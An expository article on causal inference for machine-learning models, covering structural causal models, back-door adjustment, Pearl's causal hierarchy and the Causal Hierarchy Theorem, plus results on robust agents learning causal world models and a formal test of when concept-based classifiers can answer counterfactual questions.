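# When a machine-learning model can answer causal and counterfactual questions

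## Causal questions and the models that define them

A machine-learning model is a program that computes a prediction from a description of a case, using internal numbers that a training procedure has fitted to past examples. A bank may use one to score loan applicants, and a hospital may use one to estimate a patient's risk. People affected by a prediction often want to know why the model made it and what would change it. These are causal questions, and causal inference is the field that studies how to answer them from data. The review *Causal Inference* (2025) describes the field as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and notes that it needs assumptions that studying associations alone does not require. Much of the field's current vocabulary comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

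### The program and the world

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns €50,000 a year. She may ask whether the model would have approved the same form with €55,000 in the income field. She may also ask whether earning €5,000 more would make her more likely to repay, or whether she would have repaid the loan she did not get. The bank's managers may ask how defaults would change if they lowered the approval threshold. Only the first of these questions is about the model alone.

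A question about the model asks how a program's output would change if someone changed its input or its internal values. Anyone with access to the program can answer it by making the change and running the program again, for example after editing the income field on a loan application. The answer is exact, and it is causal because the edit produced the new output. A question about the world asks how a real outcome would change if someone changed something outside the program, and rerunning the program can't answer it. If the applicant really earned more, her savings would probably grow too, so the program would receive a form with several fields changed. Whether she would repay the loan depends on her job and her other obligations, some of which no form records.

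The program's rules are in its code, which one can inspect or at least run. Somebody has to write down the rules for the world, and the standard way to do this is with a structural causal model.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model is a set of equations saying how each variable arises from its direct causes and from unobserved background factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, build it from four parts: a set U of background variables, whose values come from outside the model; a set V of variables that the model explains; one function for each variable in V; and a probability distribution over U. Each function has the form

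V_i ← f_i(PA_i, U_i)

where PA_i, the parents of V_i, are the other variables in V that the function takes as arguments, and U_i are its background factors. So long as no variable feeds back into its own causes, fixing the background factors fixes everything else. All the chance in the model therefore sits in the distribution over U.

The arrow replaces the equals sign to show that an assignment runs in only one direction. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example of a disease x and a symptom y, with y = βx + u, where u collects everything else that affects the symptom. Rearranging the equation gives x = (y − u)/β, which might lead a reader to think that the symptom causes the disease.

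A causal graph shows the direction of causation but omits the details of the functions. It has a node for each variable in V and an arrow from A to B wherever A is an argument of B's function. A variable's descendants are the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forwards. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them move together even if neither affects the other. Pearl stresses that the assumptions in such a graph lie in the missing arrows, since drawing an arrow only allows for an effect, while omitting one rules it out.

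In a textbook example from *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016), hot weather raises both ice cream sales and violent crime. Sales figures therefore help predict crime, but shutting the ice cream shops would not change the crime rate. In the model, shutting the shops means replacing the function that determines sales from temperature with a constant and leaving every other function unchanged. In the graph, this removes all arrows into "sales". Setting a variable X to x in this way is written do(X = x). P(y | x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to be x, and P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of Y that would hold if someone set X to x in every case.

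The definition assumes that the intervention has no side effects. For example, forcing a drug on patients with religious objections might affect their recovery in ways that ordinary use of the drug does not. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell require the modeller to include any such side effect explicitly in the model.

### Back-door adjustment

Often nobody can run the experiment, and researchers have only records of what people did anyway. Suppose that gender, Z, influences both who takes a drug, X, and who recovers, Y, and that the drug also affects recovery. An intervention on X cuts the arrow from Z to X. It leaves alone the proportions of men and women, P(z), and it leaves alone the recovery rate for people of a given gender and drug use, P(y | x, z). Averaging those recovery rates over the population's gender mix therefore gives the effect of an intervention that nobody carried out:

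P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) is the same sum with P(z | x), the gender mix among the people who ended up with x, as the weights, and these weights introduce the confounding.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell apply the formula to an example with 700 patients, 357 men and 343 women. Among the men, 93% of those who took the drug recovered, compared with 87% of those who did not. Among the women, the rates were 73% and 69%. The formula gives a recovery rate of 0.832 if everyone takes the drug and 0.782 if no one does, a gain of five percentage points. When the sexes are pooled, however, the takers recovered less often than the others, 78% compared with 83%. This happens because three quarters of the takers were women, who recovered less often than men with or without the drug.

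Gender suffices here because it is the only parent of X in the graph. Adjusting for all the parents of X always works, but some of them may be missing from the data. The back-door criterion is more general. It says that the formula holds for any set Z that contains no descendant of X and blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. (A path may run against the direction of its arrows.) A set blocks a path if the path passes through a member of the set that has an arrow leaving it along the path, or through a node where two arrows meet head to head and neither that node nor any of its descendants is in the set. The data must also include some cases with X = x for each value z, because otherwise P(y | x, z) is undefined and cannot be averaged.

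In a hypothetical study, socioeconomic status affects both a patient's weight and the decision to take a drug, and weight affects recovery. If the researchers did not record status, they can adjust for weight instead, because the only back-door path from the drug to recovery runs through status and then weight.

The ban on descendants keeps adjustment from removing part of the effect. If a drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients with equal blood pressure at the end of the study hides part of the benefit. Adjusting for a node where arrows meet, which is a common effect of two variables, can create an association between those variables. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but anyone who learns that at least one coin landed tails, and then sees that one landed heads, knows that the other landed tails.

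Whether a set of variables meets the criterion depends on the graph, which is a claim about the world. Pearl holds that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. A mistaken assumption of this kind biases an estimate about as much with a million records as with a thousand.

### Three levels of question

Pearl's scheme sorts questions into three levels. Association is about what goes with what, intervention is about what happens if someone acts, and a counterfactual is about what would have happened in a particular observed case had something been different. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives an everyday example of each: what a symptom indicates about a disease, whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache, and whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache.

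A model with a single interesting equation is enough to work through all of them. An eye disease blinds most patients within a day unless they receive treatment. Let T = 1 stand for treatment, B = 1 for blindness and U = 1 for a rare condition that reverses the treatment's effect. Doctors cannot detect the condition in time, so their decision to treat does not depend on it. Blindness follows the rule

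B = T·U + (1 − T)(1 − U), with P(U = 1) = 0.01.

Setting T = 1 for everyone reduces the rule to B = U, so P(B = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 0.01. Setting T = 0 reduces it to B = 1 − U, so P(B = 1 | do(T = 0)) = 0.99. A doctor who knows only this should treat. Since T and B have no common cause here, the rates observed without intervening are the same. For example, 1% of the patients whom doctors happen to treat go blind.

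Such agreement is specific to the example, and Bareinboim and colleagues construct a drug model in which it fails badly. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease; they always survive with the drug and survive 70% of the time without it. The others always die with the drug and survive 30% of the time without it. Physicians mostly give the drug to patients with hypertension, a symptom that only resistant patients show. As a result, 74% of the patients who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who did not. Yet only 25% of all patients would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if no one did. A program that predicts better survival for patients who took the drug is correct, but a health official who handed out the drug because of that prediction would cause more deaths.

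Counterfactuals need a further calculation. Suppose a patient with the eye disease received the treatment and went blind, and we want to know whether this patient would have gone blind without it. The answer should use what the outcome revealed about this patient. The 99% rate of blindness among untreated patients, which suggests the answer is yes, leaves this out. The method for using that information has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

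1. Abduction: infer the background factors from the facts. With T = 1 and B = 1, the rule becomes 1 = U, so the patient has the rare condition.
2. Action: change T to 0 and leave the rule for B as it was.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome with U = 1 and T = 0. The rule gives B = 0·1 + 1·0 = 0.

This patient would have recovered without treatment, although treating was the right decision given what the doctor knew. If a laboratory test for the rare condition came back negative some days later, it would show that the model behind this conclusion was wrong.

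In most models the facts do not determine a single value of U, so abduction yields a probability distribution over the background factors, and prediction averages over it. In the drug model of Bareinboim and colleagues, about 2% of the patients who went without the drug and died would have survived with it. Of those who went without it and lived, about 89% would have died had they taken it. The physicians had chosen their patients well, even though their prescribing would have looked like weak evidence for treating everyone.

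The steps also show how the levels relate. According to *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), leaving out the action gives an associational question, and keeping the action but leaving out abduction gives an interventional one. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) adds that interventional questions are typically about the future, given present observations, while counterfactual questions are about events that have already occurred. A model that supports counterfactual answers also supports the other two kinds, but a theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that the reverse almost never holds.

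Experiments can answer some counterfactual questions as well as interventional ones. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025) discusses counterfactual randomization, which can sample, for instance, how people who would naturally follow one diet fare under another. But no randomized experiment yields the probability that a person would have one outcome with a treatment and a different one without it, since that requires observing both outcomes for the same person.

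### What data and assumptions can settle

The eye example took the equation for B as known. Suppose instead that researchers had only the results of a clinical trial, in which 1% of treated patients and 99% of untreated patients went blind. A different population would produce the same rates: 98% of patients go blind only if untreated, 1% go blind either way and 1% recover either way. In that population, a treated patient who went blind would have gone blind without the treatment too. The trial cannot distinguish this population from the one in the eye example, however many patients it enrols.

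Under Pearl's definition, a quantity is identifiable if any two causal models that satisfy the stated assumptions and generate the same distribution of data also agree on that quantity. The average effect of the eye treatment is identifiable from the trial, but identifying what would have happened to the blind patient requires an additional assumption as strong as the equation for B.

Identifiability can also fail one level lower. If an unmeasured genotype makes people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer, then data on smoking and cancer alone cannot determine the effect of smoking on cancer. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell show that adding data on tar deposits in the lungs can make the effect identifiable, even though the genotype remains hidden. This depends on the assumptions that smoking affects cancer only through tar and that the genotype affects tar only through smoking.

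A model that is easy to read does not necessarily answer causal questions. In ordinary usage, a machine-learning model is interpretable if a person can follow how its inputs become outputs, as with a short decision tree or a score that adds a fixed number of points for each input. Causal interpretability requires instead that the models that fit the data equally well agree on the causal answer. For example, suppose an analyst fits a straight line to predict crime from ice cream sales. The line has one slope, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Closing the ice cream shops would lower sales and therefore the predicted crime rate, but the actual crime rate would not change.

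## Why accurate prediction does not settle causal questions

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by how well it predicts new cases of the same kind as its training data. A model can predict such cases accurately without having learned how the variables affect one another. Two examples with coins show this, and a theorem shows that the examples are typical.

### Two coins and one set of data

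Let X be a fair coin, and let Y copy X with a 10% chance of error. As a structural causal model, this is

X ← U, Y ← X ⊕ N, with P(U = 1) = 0.5 and P(N = 1) = 0.1.

The symbol ⊕ is "exclusive or", which equals 1 when its two arguments differ and 0 when they match, so N = 1 means a copying error. Now turn the copying around, so that Y is the fair coin and X copies it:

Y ← U, X ← Y ⊕ N.

In both models, X and Y are both 1 in 45% of cases and both 0 in another 45%. Each of the two possible mismatches occurs in 5%, so it is impossible to tell from a record of past cases, however long, which model produced it. In both models, the best way to predict Y from X is to guess that they match, which is right 90% of the time.

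The models' predictions differ when someone sets X to 1. If Y copies X, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9. If X copies Y, setting X removes the arrow into X and leaves Y as a fair coin flip, so that probability is 0.5.

The data do put some limits on the answer. Setting X to 1 changes nothing in the cases where X was already 1. X and Y were both 1 in 45% of all cases, and X was 1 while Y was 0 in another 5%, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) must lie between 0.45 and 0.95. If X and Y may have a hidden common cause, every value in that range is possible.

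Recording a third variable does not always help. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with two possible causal chains. In the first, Z copies X with some errors, and Y copies Z with some errors. The second runs the other way, from Y through Z to X. Both chains generate the same data, and in both, X gives no further information about Y once Z is known. With a 10% error rate at each step, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.82 if the chain starts at X and 0.5 if it starts at Y.

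A treatment can also work even when treatment and recovery are uncorrelated in the data. Suppose each patient has two hidden coin tosses and receives the treatment only if they match. Patients whose first toss is heads recover with or without treatment. The treatment would also cure patients who toss tails and then heads, but they never receive it because their tosses differ. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. If everyone received the treatment, 75% would recover.

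### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

An experiment that sets X and observes Y would show whether Y copies X or X copies Y. But as the eye treatment showed, two models can make the same predictions for every experiment and different predictions for an individual patient. Let X and U be independent fair coin flips, where X = 1 means that a patient received a treatment and U is an unrecorded trait. Let Y = 1 mean recovery, and suppose that Y = U in one model and Y = X ⊕ U in the other.

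| Trait | Recovery if Y = U | Recovery if Y = X ⊕ U |
|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | never | only with treatment |
| U = 1 | always | only without treatment |

If Y = U, the treatment has no effect on anyone. If Y = X ⊕ U, it cures half of the patients and harms the other half. In both models the recovery rate is 50% with or without the treatment, so a randomized trial of any size would find no average effect.

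A patient who received the treatment and recovered has X = 1 and Y = 1. Whether this patient would have recovered without treatment (X = 0) depends on which equation holds. If Y = U, then U = 1, and the patient would have recovered anyway. If Y = X ⊕ U, then U = 0, and the patient would not have recovered, because Y would have been 0 ⊕ 0 = 0. If a fraction p of patients follow Y = U and the rest follow Y = X ⊕ U, every experiment still gives the same results, but the probability that this patient would have recovered anyway is p.

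Bareinboim and colleagues point out that such a difference can decide who is to blame when a treated patient dies.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues show that failures of this kind are the normal case. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem concerns three levels of causal questions: association, intervention and counterfactual. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one, for a given structural causal model, if every model with the same observed variables that matches it on all lower-level questions also matches it on all higher-level ones. If the interventional level collapsed to the associational one, for instance, knowing all the associations would be enough to work out the effect of every intervention. They prove that for almost all structural causal models, no level collapses to a lower one.

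The theorem covers models without feedback loops, in which finitely many observed variables each take finitely many values. A finite list of probabilities describes everything such a model implies at all three levels, so one can treat each model as a point in a finite-dimensional space. The points where any collapse occurs have total volume zero, just as a line on a sheet of paper has zero area. "Almost all" therefore means that a model picked at random from this space, using any smooth probability distribution, has zero chance of showing a collapse.

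Collapse is still possible even though its probability is zero, and real systems are not random draws. Bareinboim and colleagues mention deterministic relationships as a case in which counterfactuals can follow from experiments. However, they find no case in which associations alone determine the effects of interventions. If variables affect one another, a single hidden cause could produce the same data without those effects. Otherwise, the same data could come from a system with an effect that never shows up in passive observation, as with the treatment that never reached the patients it would have cured.

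*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on volume. It shows that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models. In topology, a meager set is negligible because of how its points are spread through the space.

The theorem assumes complete knowledge of the lower level, so more data or computing power does not get around it. It still allows answers to particular questions, and answers that rest on assumptions. For example, back-door adjustment derives the effect of an intervention from associations, but only after someone has supplied a causal graph.

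Neural networks might seem to offer a way out, because a large enough network can approximate practically any function. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, examine this idea using structural causal models whose functions are neural networks. They prove that for any structural causal model with finitely many discrete variables and no feedback loops, some such network model matches it at all three levels. They also prove that the hierarchy theorem still applies. For almost every true model, some networks reproduce the observational data perfectly and still give wrong answers about interventions. On the coin data, for example, a network that computes Y from X and one that computes X from Y can fit equally well. Making them larger would not help anyone choose between them. (A language model is in a somewhat different position, since its training text includes reports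 of experiments and people's causal claims.)

Readable models face the same limit, because the theorem does not depend on what form the fitted model takes. The best straight line for predicting Y from X in the coin data is

predicted Y = 0.1 + 0.8X.

If Y copies X, the line's slope of 0.8 is the effect of X on Y, since setting X to 1 instead of 0 raises the probability that Y = 1 from 0.1 to 0.9. If X copies Y, the line is the same, but setting X has no effect on Y.

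### Why one regression does not give every effect

A linear regression predicts an outcome by multiplying each input by a number, its coefficient, and adding up the results. Even if one coefficient is a sound estimate of an effect, the others may not be. Epidemiological papers often list all the coefficients together in their second table, and Westreich and Greenland (2013) warn in *The Table 2 Fallacy* that this format leads readers to misinterpret them.

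Consider an invented example. Each daily cup of coffee raises a person's blood pressure by 2 points. Each point of blood pressure raises a heart-risk score by 3, and each cup also raises the score by 1 in some other way. With no other common causes, a regression of the score on both inputs gives

predicted score = constant + 3 × (blood pressure) + 1 × (cups of coffee).

The coefficient of blood pressure is its full effect because the regression adjusts for coffee, which confounds blood pressure and the score. The coefficient of coffee is only part of its effect because coffee also acts through blood pressure, which is therefore a mediator. One more cup raises the score by 1 directly and by 2 × 3 = 6 through blood pressure, or 7 in total. A reader who took coffee's coefficient as its total effect would underestimate that effect by a factor of seven.

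If coffee itself is confounded, its coefficient can even have the wrong sign. Suppose that wealthier people drink more coffee, and that wealth, which nobody recorded, lowers the risk score and affects blood pressure only through coffee. If each extra cup goes with half a unit more wealth on average, and each unit of wealth lowers the score by 4, omitting wealth changes the coefficient of coffee by −2, from 1 to −1. The coefficient of blood pressure is still correct at 3, because adjusting for coffee also blocks the path through wealth. Coffee now appears to protect the heart, although each cup still raises the score by 7.

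Estimating the effect of coffee would take a different regression, one that includes wealth and leaves out blood pressure. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a single regression applies the same adjustments to every variable in it, even though a confounder for one effect may be a mediator or a common effect for another. *Reflection on modern methods* concludes that a different exposure generally needs a different model. In its example, a model built to estimate how starting chemotherapy affects the risk of a blood clot does not also give the total effects of the other variables in it.

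### The pneumonia model

A well-known medical case shows what can happen when predictions guide decisions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another program learned readable rules from the same data, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

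The rule described a real pattern. Pneumonia patients who also had asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Sending them home because of their low predicted risk would have deprived them of the care that made it low.

Suppose that 95% of asthma patients with pneumonia go to intensive care, where 5% of them die, and the rest stay home, where 25% die. Their overall death rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%. If the death rate for other patients is 10%, a model that ranks asthma patients as safer is correct about the records. But the hospital needs to know the death rate for asthma patients if it sends them home, P(death | do(home), asthma), which is 25%. If every asthma patient had gone to intensive care, the hospital would have no records of asthma patients at home from which to estimate that rate.

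The project's members decided not to use the neural network, partly because it might have learned other patterns of this kind that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model that adds up separate contributions from individual variables and pairs of variables. It also assigned asthma patients a lower risk, but because the contributions were separate, the researchers could find and remove the one for asthma.

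Doctors could spot a rule that made no medical sense because they could read the model. But they were suspicious because of what they already knew about asthma, and might have mistaken a misleading rule about a less familiar condition for a discovery. Even with the asthma term removed, the model can't answer the hospital's question. With the invented figures, it would assign asthma patients a risk of about 10%, the rate for otherwise similar patients, when their risk at home is 25%.

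### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

The pneumonia model predicted well as long as hospitals kept to their routine. Performing well after conditions change is a more demanding test, and there is a strong case that it does require causal knowledge. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent able to make good decisions under a large enough set of changed conditions must have learned a causal model of its environment. The result holds regardless of the agent's architecture or training.

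In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, a numerical score that depends on the decision and the environment. They represent a distribution shift, which is a change in the process that generates the data, as an intervention. They use local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone, for instance by fixing it or flipping it, and mixtures, which apply different local interventions with given probabilities. The agent is told which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. Its regret is the expected utility it loses by not using the best possible decision rule.

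For almost all environments that meet their assumptions, the decisions of an agent with zero regret under every such mixture determine a causal model, including the graph and the probabilities, of all variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility. If the agent has a small regret, its decisions determine an approximate model. The errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the graph may lack some weak causal links.

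The two coins show how to infer an agent's causal knowledge from its decisions. Suppose an agent must guess Y without seeing either coin and scores a point if it is right. Someone sets X to 1 with probability q and otherwise sets Y to 0, and the agent knows q. If Y copies X, then Y = 1 with probability 0.9q, so the best guess switches from 0 to 1 when q passes 5/9. If X copies Y, that probability is 0.5q, and the best guess remains 0 for every q below 1. An observer who sees an agent that always makes the best guess switch at 5/9 can therefore calculate that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 ÷ (5/9) = 0.9. An agent that has learned only from passive records of the coins has no basis for choosing where to switch.

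The method works even with fairly poor agents. Richens and Everitt simulated 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. Even when they allowed the agent a regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two available decisions, they recovered the correct direction of causation in about 90% of the environments, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

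The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect the utility. This is true of labelling an image but not of driving a car.
- The best decision rule depends on the conditions. Otherwise an agent could succeed everywhere with one fixed rule and no causal knowledge.
- The agent performs well under local interventions on all the environment's variables, including those it cannot observe. These variables must include all common causes.
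- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable changes how widely the utility varies but never its average.

Few real systems have shown competence under such a wide range of interventions. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer shifts to encode some causal knowledge, but less.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot moving products around a factory. An earlier version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, gives an algorithm that recovers the causal model from optimal decisions, except for the mechanisms of the variables that the decision directly affects. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows which shift it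 faces, whereas *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) does not assume that the agent is told its task or domain. Any knowledge of the world must then be in the agent's memory of its own experience.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue many goals in a single, unchanging environment. They assume that the agent observes the environment fully, and they ask what its choices reveal about the transition probabilities, P, which give the chance of each next state after each action. Suppose the agent can pursue goals with up to n successive steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine each P with an error of at most

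√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with P = 0.5, the choices of an optimal agent that can handle 51 steps determine the probability to within 0.1. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal even if its choices give no information about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, although the estimates from random agents are less accurate.

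Transition probabilities are a limited kind of causal knowledge. They describe what follows from the agent's own actions, but they generally do not show which of two variables in the same state affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

These results are consistent with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which limits what anyone can infer from associations alone. Richens and Everitt start with an agent that already decides well under interventions, so a list of its decisions provides information about interventions. They do not show that an agent could learn to do this from passive data, and they point out that no agent can learn to adapt this well unless the training data and any built-in assumptions are enough to identify the causal model.

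They show that neither a small part of the causal model nor a rule of thumb that works without one is enough to make good decisions across a wide enough range of shifts. This doesn't follow from the hierarchy theorem alone. If hospitals began sending asthma patients home, for example, a system that still made good decisions after this and every other such change would have to encode how intensive care affects survival. High accuracy under the old routine would not be evidence that it encodes this effect.

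Even a perfectly adaptable agent may be unable to answer counterfactual questions. The model that Richens and Everitt recover consists of a causal graph and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. This is enough to predict the results of interventions, but it does not include the equations that determine what happens in an individual case. Every intervention on the treatment or the recovery gives the same probabilities whether Y = U or Y = X ⊕ U, so the same decisions are best in both models. It is therefore impossible to tell from those decisions whether the treated patient who recovered would have recovered without treatment.

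## A test for whether a class of models can answer a counterfactual question

Researchers called machine-learning models "causally interpretable" for several years before anyone defined what such a model must be able to do. In *Machine Learning Interpretability*, Karim, Mishra and colleagues (2018) turned Pearl's three levels of question into three levels of interpretability. The lowest covers which features matter most for a prediction, and the highest covers how the predicted class would have changed if a feature had been absent. They outlined a system with one layer for each level but did not build it. A black-box model would find the features that correlate with the output, a causal graph drawn with expert help would show which of them are causes, and structural equations for those causes would be used to answer the counterfactual questions.

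*Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) applied the term to all models that "aim to answer causal questions". The survey covers methods that estimate a single neuron's effect on a network's output, methods that search for the smallest change that would get a credit application accepted, causal definitions of fairness, and ways of checking causal relationships found in data.

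A label that records an aim does not help anyone choose between two programs that share the aim but give opposite answers. This label also covered both questions about the model and questions about the world. How a model's decision would change if an input were different is a question about the model, so rerunning the program with the changed input answers it, although Moraffah and colleagues write that traditional interpretable models cannot show this. An ordinary classifier has no hidden background factors, so the interventional and counterfactual versions of the question have the same answer.

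### The definition

*From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) replaced the aim with a condition that a class of models either meets or fails. Its main example is a program that classifies photographs of faces as attractive or not. The paper describes the face, the photograph and the prediction with a single structural causal model in three stages. The first stage produces the concepts, V, which are features with human names, such as "smiling", rather than raw inputs such as pixels. In the second, a function turns the concepts and further background factors, U_X, into the image X. In the third, a classifier computes the prediction Ŷ, where the hat distinguishes the program's output from the true label Y.

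A black-box model's classifier predicts the label from pixels, while a concept-based model's classifier predicts it from concepts. Since a camera records only pixels, a concept-based model in practice also needs an extractor that estimates the concepts from the image. Developers usually train the extractor on images labeled with concepts.

A "model" in this setting is more than a program. It combines a classifier with an account of how faces and photographs come about. A class of models, Ω′, contains every such combination in which the classifier takes a given kind of input. The class is causally interpretable with respect to a question Q if

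Q(M₁) = Q(M₂) for all M₁ and M₂ in Ω′ with P_M₁(V, X, Ŷ) = P_M₂(V, X, Ŷ).

In words, any two models in the class that imply the same frequencies for every combination of concepts, image and prediction must also give the same answer to Q. This is identifiability under the assumption that the model belongs to the class. The property applies to a class paired with a question, so a class can pass for one question and fail for another, and a single trained network can't be classed as causally interpretable or uninterpretable on its own.

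Hwang and colleagues focus on questions of the form Q(W) = P(Ŷ_W | X), the distribution of the prediction for a given image if the concepts in W had been different. For instance, P(Ŷ_{S=0} = 1 | X = x) is the probability that the program would have classified the person in photograph x as attractive if that person had not smiled. Answering such a question takes knowledge of the world as well as access to the program, because the change happens to a person and the outcome is the program's output.

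### Four models of one photograph

In the face example, S = 1 means smiling, F = 1 means that the person is a woman and F = 0 a man, and C = 1 means high cheekbones. The equations are

S ← U_S,
F ← U_F ⊕ U_S,
C ← U_C1 if S = 0, and C ← U_C2 if S = 1,

with independent background factors and P(U_S = 1) = 0.6, P(U_F = 1) = 0.4, P(U_C1 = 1) = 0.3 and P(U_C2 = 1) = 0.6. One can picture U_S as the occasion. Everyone at a party smiles and nobody else does, and women make up 60% of the people at parties and 40% of the people elsewhere. Smiling affects the cheekbones: 60% of smiling faces have high ones, compared with 30% of the others. Gender and smiling are correlated, but neither affects the other.

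Photograph x shows a smiling man with high cheekbones, so F = 0, S = 1 and C = 1. The program classifies him as attractive. Would it still have done so if he had not smiled?

Suppose a party leaves a second trace in the picture, such as balloons in the background, and consider two black-box models. In one, the classifier responds to the smile, so Ŷ = S. In the other, it responds to the balloons, so Ŷ = U_S. Because S always equals U_S, the two classifiers give the same output for every photograph that occurs. But if this man had kept a straight face, the balloons would still have been there. With S = 0 and U_S = 1, the first model gives 0 and the second gives 1.

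Hwang and colleagues prove that the class of black-box models fails in this way for every question of the form Q(W), whatever the causal graph of the concepts.

A concept-based classifier cannot respond to balloons unless "balloons" is one of its concepts. Two concept-based models can still disagree. Suppose both classifiers output 1 if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. If the man had not smiled, the prediction would have depended entirely on whether he would have had high cheekbones.

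The first model uses the equations above. Since he was smiling, his high cheekbones show that U_C2 = 1, but they carry no information about U_C1, which determines C when S = 0. The answer is therefore P(U_C1 = 1) = 0.3.

The second model replaces the equation for the cheekbones with

C ← (S or U_C1) and U_C2, with P(U_C1 = 1) = 0.5 and P(U_C2 = 1) = 0.6.

Here U_C2 is something like a bone structure without which nobody has high cheekbones. Among smiling people C = U_C2, which is 1 in 60% of cases. Among the others both factors must be 1, which happens in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases. The data are the same as before. This time, though, the photograph shows that the man has the bone structure, and he would have kept it without the smile. His cheekbones would have been high whenever U_C1 = 1, so the answer is 0.5. (In a version of the paper from May 2025, Hwang and colleagues print 0.2 for the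 first model, but their equations give 0.3.)

Both models predict high cheekbones for 60% of people told to smile and 30% of people told not to so, as with the eye treatment, an experiment would not distinguish between them.

The class fails the test, but the data still limit its answers. If smiling and high cheekbones have no hidden common cause, 60% of people would have high cheekbones when smiling and 30% when not. So between 0% and 30% of people would have them either way. Dividing by 60% gives a probability between 0 and 0.5 that the man in the photograph would still have high cheekbones if he were not smiling. Every concept-based model with this classifier that fits the data gives an answer in that range, so "probably not, or at best an even chance" is a justified reply. The definition does not distinguish this case from that of the black-box models, whose answers were 0 and 1.

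### The graphical criterion

A developer can avoid the disagreement by leaving some concepts out of the classifier. Let T be the set of concepts that the classifier uses, let W be the set that the question changes, and let ND(W) be the concepts that are not descendants of anything in W. Hwang and colleagues prove that the class of models with inputs T is causally interpretable with respect to Q(W) if and only if

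T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W).

In other words, the classifier must not use any concept that the change would affect, unless the question also fixes that concept's value.

To see why, consider what it takes to recompute the prediction. One needs the value of each input in the imagined situation. The question itself supplies the values of the concepts in W. Concepts that W does not affect keep their actual values, which the extractor estimates from the photograph. A descendant of W might have come out differently, and for a particular person this depends on background factors that the data do not reveal. The proof separates these parts. If Z is the set of inputs that the question does not fix, then

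P(ŷ_w′ | x) = Σ_{v,z} P(ŷ | z, w′) P(z_w′ | v, x) P(v | x).

The first factor is the classifier and the last is the extractor. The middle factor is the probability that the inputs in Z would have had the values z, for a person whose actual concepts are v. If Z contains no descendant of W, this factor is 1 when z matches v and 0 otherwise. If Z contains a descendant of W, the data don't determine the factor, according to an earlier theorem on counterfactual identifiability.

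When the criterion holds, the middle factor drops out and leaves a formula that uses only the two trained components:

P(Ŷ_w′ | x) = Σ_t P(Ŷ | w′ ∩ T, t \ W) P(t | x).

The sum runs over the possible values t of the inputs. The formula replaces the inputs that the question changes with their new values, w′ ∩ T, and keeps the others, t \ W. Suppose the face classifier uses only smiling and gender, and outputs 1 if the person is smiling or is a woman. For the man in the photograph, setting S = 0 gives 0. Hwang and colleagues check this with two models that generate gender and smiling through different equations, and both give 0. If the extractor were only 80% sure that the photograph showed a man, the answer would be 0.2.

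One can also start from a classifier and ask which questions it supports. The only arrow between concepts in the example runs from smiling to cheekbones, and the criterion then gives the following results:

| Concepts that the question changes | Classifier using S and F | Classifier using S, F and C |
|---|---|---|
| S | yes | no |
| F | yes | yes |
| C | yes | yes |
| S and F | yes | no |
| S and C | yes | yes |
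| F and C | yes | yes |
| S, F and C | yes | yes |

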